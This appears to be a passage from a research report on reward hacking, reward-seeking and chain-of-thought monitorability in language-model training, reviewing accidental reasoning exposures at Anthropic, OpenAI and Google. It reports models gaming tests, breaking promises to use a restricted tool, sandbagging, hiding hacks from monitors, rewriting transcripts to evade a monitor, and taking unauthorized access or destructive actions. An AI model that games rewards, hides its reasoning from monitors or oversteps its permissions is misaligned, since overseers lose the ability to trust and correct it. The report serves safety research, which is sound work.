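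A developer who doesn't know about a flaw in the grader cannot find it by analysing the training record alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or similar checker decides whether an answer is right. Two versions of the working-days task could have the same tests but different rules about holidays. A program that passes the tests might then be correct under one set of rules and a hack under the other. If everything else is the same, both versions produce the same responses, rewards and model updates, so no analysis of those records can tell which programs are hacks. The argument assumes that the record contains no other information about correctness, such as results from a hidden test or judgements from a reviewer who knows the holiday rules.

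### Learning to side with the grader

Even if an action penalty stops misconduct during training, the model may have learned only that graders dislike it. An agent that refrains from hard-coding because a grader would probably notice, as in Meinke's example, acts as if detection were likely enough for honesty to earn more reward than cheating. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's conduct depends on its beliefs about graders. They call this dependence reward-seeking.

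Højmark and colleagues used checkpoints (intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on a different set of synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and academic papers. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers avoided stating these preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

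Both copies then received a coding task that required a restricted tool, and each had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The table shows how often the copies broke this promise in order to complete the task.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

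Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, define this difference as the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = p_{\text{for}} - p_{\text{against}}$$

$p_{\text{for}}$ is how often a copy shows a behaviour, in this case breaking the promise, when its documents describe a grader that rewards the behaviour and a developer who wants the opposite. $p_{\text{against}}$ is the rate for the copy whose documents reverse the two preferences. Using two copies matters because documents about a behaviour can make it more common just by drawing attention to it. In this experiment, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

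The researchers also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether Python code should use loops or comprehensions, a more compact form. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader tended to rise during training. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents instead described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. Training therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

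A further check used models that other researchers had trained to reward hack. For one based on GPT-OSS-120B, the grader gap on comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a weaker reward hacker based on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

An action penalty does little to remove reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a competent reward-seeker scores as well as a model that shares the developer's aims, so training cannot favour one over the other. If the developer finds misconduct and penalizes it, Højmark and colleagues warn that the model may only update its beliefs about what graders reward.

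The chain of thought often helps reveal the motive, and the late checkpoint in the promise experiment often stated its choice there. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the conflict and answered 4. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, however, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts but reasoned about the grader in only 30% to 32%, so some of those actions came without any written reasoning about it. These figures describe o3 before safety training and don't show how the released model behaves.

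### Honest answers that follow thoughts of hacking

The evidence so far suggests that action penalties can leave bad motives in place. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) found that training a model only on honest answers even made it hack more, apparently because the reasoning before those answers had focused on hacking.

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini short programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. They added an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and the model hacked in 28% of its responses. For each problem, they sampled ten responses and looked for one that did not hack. They removed any remaining hacks using a language model and manual checks, leaving 146 examples of honest code with the reasoning that preceded it.

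The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate these examples, but left out the instruction that had encouraged hacking. The trained model hacked significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the instruction in the training examples, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest code.

Much of the reasoning was innocent. In a language model's classification of the examples, 50% mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the function had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model that wrote the reasoning considered adding a special condition to pass the test, then decided to implement the correct logic first. In another, it planned to make a maximum-finding function match a faulty test but wrote a correct function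 anyway. The model clearly considered and rejected a hack only in the first example, because in the second it planned the hack and did not follow through.

Training on honest examples can increase hacking if it makes the model consider hacks more often. A model's hacking rate is roughly the probability that it considers a hack multiplied by the probability that it then goes ahead. A model that considers hacking in 20% of runs and goes ahead in half of those hacks 10% of the time. Suppose training raises the first probability to 60%, because the reasoning in the examples often discusses the tests, and lowers the second to 30%, because every example ends honestly. The hacking rate rises to 18%. For a model that already considered hacking in 90% of runs and went ahead in 60% of those, raising the first probability to 95% and lowering the second to 40% would reduce the rate from 54% to 38%.

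These numbers are invented, but results from other models fit the pattern. Training on the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. For every model, leaving out the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. These results also make it less likely that a hidden statistical trace in GPT-4o-mini's text was the only cause, because such traces tend to affect only models with the same origin.

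The researchers had not tested training on the code alone or on the code with rewritten reasoning, which would show how much of the effect came from explicit thoughts about hacking. The researcher who ran the experiment predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. The dataset was small, and the researchers confirmed the effect in only one setting besides a multiple-choice version of the same problems. They also reported that training on honest code without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with the instruction. A model trained with the instruction may learn to hack only when asked, which makes this comparison less striking.

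This is still the strongest case that contemplated actions matter even if the model never executes them. A developer who filters training data by outcome alone can reinforce a habit of thinking about hacks. But the effect depended on training the model on a different prompt from the one that produced its reasoning, and the researchers think it is almost certainly not why leading models hack. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the two prompts are the same, and thoughts about hacking become more common only if they occur more often in rewarded runs than in other runs.

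The experiment also doesn't show that a reasoning penalty would help. A developer could keep the original instruction, avoid generating data with prompts that encourage hacking, or choose examples with more innocent reasoning. The last option puts some pressure on the chain of thought, though less than a penalty in reinforcement learning would.

### Whether to penalize a blocked attempt

When the harness refuses a forbidden edit, the developer can penalize the attempt or let the agent continue. Researchers studied this choice in robots and games before language models became agents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a shield, a program that checks each action against formal safety rules and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one. The developer can then penalize the unsafe choice or give it the reward that the safe action earned.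 If the choice earns that reward, the agent has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions, because the shield always corrects them. A shield can also remove unsafe actions from the list before the agent chooses, so the agent never attempts one. Researchers are still developing that approach, as in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The evidence on performance is mixed. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to cross a grid while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. It found the best path only when it could propose three ranked actions at a time and received no penalty for unsafe ones. By contrast, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding a penalty whenever the safety system intervened improved training for agents learning to balance a pendulum and stabilize a quadrotor drone. *UniIntervene++*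 (2026), a paper on training robots, describes a method called RLIF that similarly treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward.

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), penalizing actions was much less reliable than both blocking and penalizing them. A person watched agents learn three Atari games for about four and a half hours, blocked actions that would cause a "catastrophe", and penalized each attempt. A neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions then took over. In *Pong*, where moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe, blocks and penalties together prevented every catastrophe. Agents that received only penalties never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty in *Pong* was larger than the most an agent could gain in a game.

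The agent that was both penalized and blocked still attempted about one catastrophe per hundred games of *Pong*. When Saunders and colleagues ended its training and made it always choose its most probable action, the attempts stopped. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting to avoid the forbidden move because, once it rarely attempted the move, it was rarely penalized. The trained agent's probability of choosing that move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Large language models may forget less readily than these small networks, but the result is a reason to keep the block after a penalty seems to have worked.

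The blocking can also fail. In *Road Runner*, dying at the right moment let the agent replay an easy level and earn more points. An early version of the blocking network prevented this for about 16 million frames, until the agent found a position at the top of the screen where the network did not detect the danger. After the researchers corrected errors in the training labels, a new version reduced deaths per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

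Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that how an agent responds to having its actions blocked depends on how its learning method assigns credit. Their agent could work in a simulation or in reality, and could do the task honestly or exploit a flaw. Honest work earned a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw added 1. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor tested its strategy in the simulation. If the strategy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real run and the agent received a reward of −3.

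| Learning method | Where it chose to work | In the simulation | In reality | Reward for the chosen run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 3 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the times the environment executes it. The supervisor replaced the exploit with an abort, so Q-learning lowered its estimate for the abort instead of the exploit, and the agent kept trying to exploit the flaw. The empirical Sarsa agent took future interventions into account and moved to the simulation, where no one would intervene. Evolution strategies score a whole policy by its total reward, and they found one that deceived the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent may be preferable despite its low reward, since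 its repeated attempts make the flaw obvious.

The usual methods for training language models credit every token with the run's total reward, even the tokens of a refused tool call, so they resemble evolution strategies more than Q-learning. Training therefore gives a language model an incentive to find hacks that the harness does not block.

The working-days task shows how large a penalty on blocked attempts would need to be. Suppose the harness blocks a share $b$ of attempts to hard-code the answers, and after a refusal the agent works honestly and passes with probability $p = 0.6$. Without a penalty, trying the hack first returns $(1-b) + 0.6b$. At $b = 0.9$ this is 0.64, slightly more than the 0.60 for honest work, so training favours trying. If each blocked attempt costs $c$, honest work returns more when

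$$c > \frac{(1-p)(1-b)}{b}$$

A penalty of just over 0.04 is enough if the harness blocks 90% of attempts, but it must exceed 0.4 if the harness blocks 50%. A reliable block therefore allows a small penalty, which does less harm when the harness blocks a legitimate action by mistake. Such mistakes are likely when an action's purpose is hard to judge, as in Gui's example of a routine command that happens to reveal newer code.

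Penalizing blocked attempts also makes it harder to tell how often the agent still tries to hack. Developers can measure this by counting the attempts when they carry no penalty. After a penalty is added, a fall in the count could mean that the agent has stopped trying or that it has found a route the harness does not recognize. The chain of thought may still help to distinguish the two.

Alshiekh and colleagues advise keeping the shield active after training whether or not the agent received penalties, because neither method guarantees that the agent has stopped choosing unsafe actions. If a developer plans to remove the shield before release, replacing forbidden actions without a penalty is riskier than also penalizing them, since the agent may have learned to rely on the correction.

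## Records from developers' own training runs

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, and many relied on flaws the researchers had planted. Commercial training is far larger and more varied, and evidence about reasoning penalties in it comes mainly from accidents. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had mistakenly exposed chains of thought to some of their graders. Google published an analysis of an existing small training run that had put direct training pressure on the reasoning.

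These runs are incomplete natural experiments because nobody designed them to measure the effect of a reasoning penalty. The ideal comparison would be a second run that differed only in what the grader could read. It would also help to know how much the reward depended on the reasoning, because a grader that can read a chain of thought may not use it in scoring.

### The exposure in Claude Mythos Preview

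According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to a limited group of customers. The error affected only tasks that involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

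A reasoning penalty was possible in 8% of episodes. In the working-days task, reward code that only runs the five tests would give the same reward whatever the reasoning contained, even if the code received the whole transcript. A preference model, which scores a response by predicting how much people would like it, could give a lower score if the chain of thought mentioned hard-coding the dates. Anthropic confirms that preference models received the reasoning in some cases, which would have supervised it to some extent. The company does not know whether the effect was significant.

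Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview provide some indirect evidence. SHADE-Arena gives a model an ordinary task and a secret side task, and measures how often the model completes the side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long chains of thought, this rate was about 0% for previous models and about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this modest but notable evidence that the model can better control what it writes in its chain of thought. On a similar test that Anthropic considers closer to its internal use, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

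The exposure may have taught the model to leave things out, which could explain the rise on SHADE-Arena, but other parts of training could also explain it. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability. Mythos Preview was also a bigger advance in capability than previous releases. Its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, was trained with the same error, so comparing the two doesn't show how an unexposed model would have performed.

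A comparison between domains might be more informative. A commenter on one of Redwood Research's posts about the error wondered whether control over the chain of thought differs between software engineering, which the error did not affect, and the three exposed domains. A difference would suggest that the exposure had an effect, though the domains also differ in other ways. Finding no difference would not rule out an effect, since a habit learned in office tasks can carry over to programming.

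Anthropic also replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model performed no worse. The model was therefore not relying on a code hidden in the exact wording. But this test cannot detect omissions, because if the reasoning doesn't mention a hack, the paraphrase won't either.

In another test, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacks so that its training monitor would be less likely to flag them. After a single attempt, the monitor still flagged every hack often enough to count as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's explanations between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically hard because it does not train against this monitor. A grader that is accidentally shown the chain of thought does give repeated feedback,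 but only as a score, so the result cannot be used to estimate the effect of that exposure.

Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk that contamination or overfitting during training had made the model's alignment evaluations misleading. It said the errors it had found in its processes were not a significant safety risk for this model, but reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable ones. The exposure also weakened Anthropic's safety argument only to a limited extent, because the argument already assumes that a model's reasoning can leave out important information. Anthropic claims only that the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about a topic that is missing from the text.

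### Earlier exposures and inherited habits

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes two other cases. An earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6 exposed the model's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research thinks even this could have affected the model because the last part of training is particularly influential. Graders also saw the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, which seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether to keep the reasoning out of training. METR, an independent evaluator, helped to clarify what had happened.

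These older cases matter because developers train new models partly on text from old ones. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models. Those models had been trained the same way on transcripts from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Filters that could read the chain of thought had also selected some of the transcripts. This selection can shape a model's reasoning without any penalty. If a filter discards transcripts in which the agent considers hard-coding the dates, the next model trains on fewer examples of that reasoning.

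As a result, even a repeat of the Mythos Preview run without the technical error would measure only what the latest exposure added, not how a model behaves when it has never been discouraged from writing certain thoughts.

Redwood Research suspects that the accidents are not the main reason for the difference it sees between Claude models and OpenAI's. It currently guesses that Claude models write out much less of their reasoning, largely because training on their outputs also affects their chains of thought. Claude does not distinguish strongly between the two and sometimes does its thinking in the output. This spillover would be much larger than that from an error in 8% of episodes. Redwood expects it mostly to make Claude less inclined to write down unnecessary thoughts, but no better at doing hard reasoning silently.

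### An action penalty in the same training process

Anthropic also penalized conduct when it trained Mythos Preview. During early internal use, the model sometimes gained access rights it had not been given, destroyed things while cleaning up or working around an obstacle, or did far more than the task required. Anthropic added several training environments (tasks with their own tools and graders) designed to provoke and penalize such behaviour. In some of them, the misbehaviour has already happened when the model takes over, so that it learns to admit what went wrong and avoid making things worse.

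These environments give no reward for completing the task, because such a reward could teach the model to misbehave more covertly. In the earlier example, which combined a reward for passing the tests with an action penalty of 0.8, honest work was better only if the grader detected more than half of the hacks. Without the reward for passing, honest work returns 0 and a hack returns $-0.8d$ on average, where $d$ is the share of hacks detected. Honest work is therefore better at any detection rate above zero. The model can still reduce the penalty by disguising its hacks, but it can't earn a positive reward that way.

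Such an environment teaches the model only what to avoid. It gives the model no practice at finishing a difficult task honestly, and the rest of the training still rewards finishing. Anthropic says it built the environments without checking them against its evaluations and deliberately made them unlike those evaluations. It also did not try to reproduce the complex internal uses where the most concerning behaviour had appeared, so any improvement there would have to come from generalization. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned release up to that point, but the model still sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. Other parts of the training also changed, so the record does not show how much of either result is due to the new penalties.

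### OpenAI's exposures and the tests that followed

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had read the reasoning of some of its recent models during reinforcement learning. Until then, OpenAI had looked like the developer that avoided this mistake. Redwood Research had praised it for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning free of training pressure, and had noted that the models were quite willing to describe an intention to misbehave.

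The graders were language models that read transcripts and gave scores that fed into the reward. Redwood Research wrote *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* after OpenAI shared a draft of its findings. The review names GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant as affected models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete records of an attempt). OpenAI found the problem after it built a system that automatically detects when training grades the chain of thought and ran it on earlier training runs.

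OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects. It compared the graders' scores with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measurable difference. The monitorability score, which summarises how well a monitor can detect certain behaviour from the reasoning, also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the exposure had not affected this score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

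Separate experiments tested how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. In all but one, the grading affected more samples than it had in any released model but did not change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds.

A constant score is informative only if the measure can detect a decline, and this one apparently can. In a passage quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI reports that its standard monitorability evaluations show lower monitorability for the later model Astra than for earlier models. If the exposure had broadly damaged the GPT-5.4 models' reasoning, such tests would probably have shown it.

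Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It said that learning of the exposure would have made it more concerned about deploying the models, but that the investigation removed about 80% of that extra concern. Its remaining concern was mainly that the models might have stopped mentioning something rare and important.

### How an average can miss a rare thought

Redwood Research illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case in which the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scores, and the grader lowers the reward only in those trajectories. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same.

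This would barely change an average. If one of a test's 1,000 transcripts mentions such a goal, losing that mention changes the overall share by 0.1 percentage points. Random variation in a test of that size can be more than ten times as large. The monitorability score might not change at all if none of its tasks involves power-seeking.

Yet the penalty would be at full strength wherever it applied. Under the group relative formula given earlier, suppose eight tries all complete a task, but the grader gives 0 to the one that mentions a forbidden goal and 1 to the rest. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so that try gets an advantage of about −2.65 and each of the others gets about +0.38. Training would discourage mentioning the goal as strongly as it would in an experiment devoted to penalizing such mentions, but less often, because they seldom appear.

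The number of times the grader scores a trajectory containing the thought depends on the size of the training run. Redwood multiplies the 1.5% of trajectories that the grader scored by the 0.1% that contain the thought, and prints the result as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The correct product is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 15 trajectories in a million. Redwood then argues that OpenAI's training, even scaled down by the printed figure, could involve more reinforcement learning than almost any study of how quickly monitorability deteriorates. The correct product reduces the amount of training in this hypothetical case to a tenth of what the printed figure implies.

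The correction weakens the argument but does not refute it. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have contained ten trillion tokens. On that assumption, trajectories with the rare thought would total 150 million tokens, or 15,000 trajectories of 10,000 tokens each. By comparison, the small experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking* used 12,800 responses in total. OpenAI knows the true size of its run but treats it as commercially sensitive.

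In another of Redwood's scenarios, the reasoning weakly influences scores in many trajectories instead of strongly influencing them in a few. OpenAI's comparison of graders cannot rule this out because graders disagree slightly anyway. The grader that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that did not about as often as those graders agreed with one another when given slightly different instructions. If such differences in instructions change 3% of scores, for example, the comparison could miss an extra 1% changed by the reasoning. If 1% of scores are affected in 1.5% of trajectories, the share of the whole run is indeed 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the figure Redwood printed for the other scenario.

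To compare such weak pressure with published experiments, Redwood assumes that its effect scales in proportion to its share of the variation in reward:

$$N_{\text{equivalent}} \approx N \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{reasoning}}}{\sigma_{\text{reward}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of trajectories, $\sigma_{\text{reward}}$ is the standard deviation of the reward, and $\sigma_{\text{reasoning}}$ is the standard deviation of the part of the reward that comes from the grader reading the reasoning. If the ratio $\sigma_{\text{reasoning}}/\sigma_{\text{reward}}$ is 1 in 10,000, a million exposed trajectories affect the chain of thought about as much as 100 trajectories in which the reward depends only on the grader's reading of the reasoning. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this rule but says researchers inside the large developers probably know more. It asked OpenAI to publish the average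 difference between the scores of graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward, which is close to this ratio.

OpenAI's separate experiments partly answer the question of how large the effect is. Redwood Research finds them compelling for the properties they measured, but training may change some properties faster than others. Almost every chain of thought shows whether the model sounds confident, while a mention of misaligned goals might appear in one of a thousand. Redwood suggested running versions of the experiments that target such rare statements.

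Redwood called it plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%, that the exposure had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other concerning things. If it had, a monitor that looks for harmful actions would probably work about as well as before, because a model that no longer mentions power-seeking goals may still have to write out a plan when it tries to act on one. But developers would lose evidence about what the model contemplates when it isn't acting, and might then miss a sign of misalignment. Later models trained on this model's text could also learn not to mention such things.

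Some of the remaining disagreement is about trust. OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they considered the rare-thought case unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood finds the analysis very reasonable if this private evidence is as good as the staff believe, but unconvincing for a reader who suspects that OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure people. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

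### A smaller run with a clear effect

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the clearest sign of harm. To estimate the effect of training on the chain of thought, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related words became 61% less common. The share of reward hacks that were silent rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

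Silent hacks increased more than it first appears, because the total number of hacks was apparently rising too. If the run began with 100 hacks per batch, and the 26% increase in associated features reflects an equal increase in hacks, the total rises to 126. Silent hacks then rise fourfold, from about 11 to 46, while open ones fall only from about 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

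The use of hacking-related words also fell much further than the number of open hacks. If all of these words had come from open hacks, each open hack would have contained, on average, less than half as many at the end as at the start. This fits the gradual route to silence described earlier, in which a model mentions a trick more vaguely before it stops mentioning it. But some of these words may have come from honest runs, for example when the model considered a hack and rejected it. In that case, part of the decline would be a loss of harmless reasoning.

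Unlike the Anthropic record, this one includes a comparison. After Google removed the grader's access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout a comparable run. Google treats this as evidence that the direct pressure caused the decline. The inference is reasonable, since a general tendency for such mentions to fade during training should have appeared in both runs. But a comparable run is weaker evidence than an otherwise identical one, because other differences could have contributed. The comparison also covers only what the model mentioned, so it does not establish that the pressure increased hacking itself, which often rises during training with or without a monitor.

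Google's model learned to hide some of its hacks when training put pressure on its reasoning, as did the Qwen coding models that Anwar and colleagues trained. The shift was less complete than in the Qwen models, and nearly two thirds of the hacks were still not hidden at the end of the run. Google's result makes it harder to dismiss obfuscation as a product of artificial tasks or deliberately planted flaws, but it comes from one small run and does not show how quickly a production model would change in the same way.

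### Dose, target and measurement

| | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | Google, small run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | About 8% of episodes | 1.5% of trajectories | Direct pressure in one small run |
| Known influence on the reward | Some supervision, amount unknown | Too small to detect | Enough for Google to infer an effect |
| Main measurement | Ability to complete a secret task unnoticed | Monitorability score | Share of hacks that were silent |
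| Comparison | Earlier models, including exposed ones | Earlier stages of the same training | Comparable run with the reasoning hidden |
| Result | Rose from about 0% to 3.8% | Fairly constant | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The amount of pressure on the reasoning probably explains part of the difference between Google's result and OpenAI's, but the percentages in the table can't be used to compare that pressure. Anthropic's share of exposed training was about five times OpenAI's, but the pressure could still have been weaker if most of Anthropic's reward code didn't use the reasoning. OpenAI has evidence that access to the reasoning changed its graders' scores very little. Google's pressure was strong enough to produce a difference from the comparable run.

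The effect also depends on which reasoning the reward targets. Google's run produced enough hacks to track how openly the model described them, so a penalty on such descriptions would have applied often. The GPT-5.4 graders were general parts of the reward, and the thought that worries Redwood might appear in one trajectory in a thousand, so even a grader that reacted strongly to it would rarely be triggered. Anthropic's error affected office and computer tasks, where a preference model might respond more to the tone of the reasoning than to any forbidden plan. That could make the chain of thought more polished without changing how often the model admits to a hack.

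Most of all, the developers measured different things. Google checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hacks that occurred, which is closest to what a developer needs to know. OpenAI's score covers several kinds of behaviour and would probably reveal a change as large as Google's in those kinds, but it could miss a change in a rare behaviour. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can keep a secret when instructed to, while Google's figures show how often a model left out its hacks without such an instruction. A model could get better at keeping secrets on instruction without leaving out its hacks more often.

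The results are therefore compatible, since strong pressure on a common kind of thought can hide misconduct and weak, accidental pressure can leave average monitorability almost unchanged. The results don't show how much pressure between those levels is safe. Counting silent hacks as Google did, in checkpoints from before and after the exposures at Anthropic and OpenAI, would make the comparison more direct, although it would still miss thoughts that never led to a hack.

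Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover and training on text from earlier models had a larger effect on monitorability than OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning. It warns developers not to focus so much on keeping graders from seeing the reasoning that they neglect these other influences.

### Finding exposed reasoning before training

Once training has finished, a developer can test for damage but may have no unexposed version of the model to compare it with. Finding the error before training avoids that problem. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random samples of the exact input that the reward code or reward model receives. If 8% of those inputs contain a chain of thought, the chance of finding none in the sample is about 1 in 4,000. The inspector has to know that the reasoning should not be there, and Redwood thinks poor communication may have been part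 of Anthropic's problem.

Inspecting samples by hand is unlikely to find a very small exposure. The earlier Opus 4.6 error affected less than 0.01% of samples. Even at 0.01%, inspecting 100 samples would have only about a 1% chance of finding a single case, and a 95% chance would require inspecting about 30,000. Because that exposure was concentrated near the end of training, Redwood suggests paying special attention to such influential stages. Checking before the first production run is also difficult in practice, because the developer may not yet have a representative sample of the environments that the run will use.

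Developers can automate a more direct test by changing only the chain of thought in a recorded trajectory and checking whether the reward changes. This test matches this report's definition of a reasoning penalty, so it does not flag reward code that receives the reasoning but ignores it. Language-model graders often give slightly different scores to the same text, which makes small effects harder to detect. If scores on a ten-point scale vary with a standard deviation of one point, detecting an average shift of 0.1 points would take roughly 1,600 pairs of original and edited trajectories.

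Random rewording would miss a grader that reacts only to rare statements about power-seeking, because few ordinary trajectories contain them. To check for this, the developer would have to insert such statements into otherwise ordinary reasoning and compare the scores. In the working-days task, the developer could add a sentence that considers and rejects hard-coding the dates, leave the honest code unchanged, and see whether the reward falls, which would mean the grader is penalizing the thought.

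Redwood Research says it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic, but estimates that the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours to notice. Setting up a process to catch most faulty environments before training might have taken a couple of person-weeks. Checking only after those two models had trained could still have kept the same error out of Mythos Preview.

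## Tests of how readable released models' reasoning is

A developer can compare checkpoints from different stages of training, but outsiders usually have only the finished model. They can still measure how well a monitor predicts the model's behaviour from its chain of thought, whether the model can change that text when asked, and how much it can work out without writing anything. These tests also help show whether leaving thoughts unpenalized is enough to keep them readable. Some leading models became harder to monitor during 2026 even though their developers had a policy of not penalizing thoughts.

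### How OpenAI scores monitorability

The evaluation that OpenAI published in December 2025 consists of 13 tests with a total of 24 environments. In each, a monitor tries to predict some property of the model's behaviour. There are three types of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning of why the answer changed.
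- In a process test, the problem has only a few valid solutions. Human experts list them, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, researchers can check the property directly, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict it from the reasoning or the actions.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain how OpenAI scores an intervention item. It samples the model 30 times without the change and 30 times with it. Suppose the item is a multiple-choice question and the change is a hint towards answer B. If the model chooses B in 6 runs without the hint and in 24 runs with it, the total effect of the hint is

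$$TE = p_1 - p_0 = \frac{24}{30} - \frac{6}{30} = 0.6$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the rates of answering B with and without the hint. Nobody can say which of the 24 answers came from the hint, because the model sometimes chooses B anyway. But the hint must account for at least $TE/p_1$ of them, which is 75%, or 18 answers. The monitor therefore gets full marks for detection if it reports that the hint mattered in at least 18 of the 24 runs.

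The final score, called g-mean², also accounts for false alarms:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{share of true cases detected} \times \text{share of other cases cleared}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of hacks and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.72, while one that flags every run scores 0, however common hacking is. Plain accuracy would be misleadingly high for the monitor that flags every run wherever most runs are hacks, as in Anwar and colleagues' coding experiment.

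The score is meaningful only if the behaviour occurs. In an OpenAI test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), monitorability appeared to fall late in a reinforcement learning run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had probably stopped sandbagging on most of the questions, so the test was penalizing the monitor for failing to explain ordinary mistakes.

They now use 18 of the 30 samples in each condition to decide whether an item has a real effect, and the other 12 to calculate its score. An item counts only if its effect is more than 1.96 times the standard error. If the model gives the hinted answer in 5 of 18 runs without the hint and 7 of 18 with it, the difference is 0.11 and the threshold is about 0.31, so the item is excluded. With this filter, fewer than a tenth of the sandbagging items were still valid from about step 600 onward, too few to report a score. Under the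 old method, a developer could have mistaken an improvement in behaviour for obfuscation.

A chain of thought can score high even if it leaves out part of the computation. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips writing 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. A monitor that can fill in this step can still follow the reasoning.

### Early results

Most of the leading reasoning models that OpenAI tested in 2025 were fairly monitorable. But scores were very low on a test called Scruples, in which the monitor has to recognize reasoning about flattering the user.

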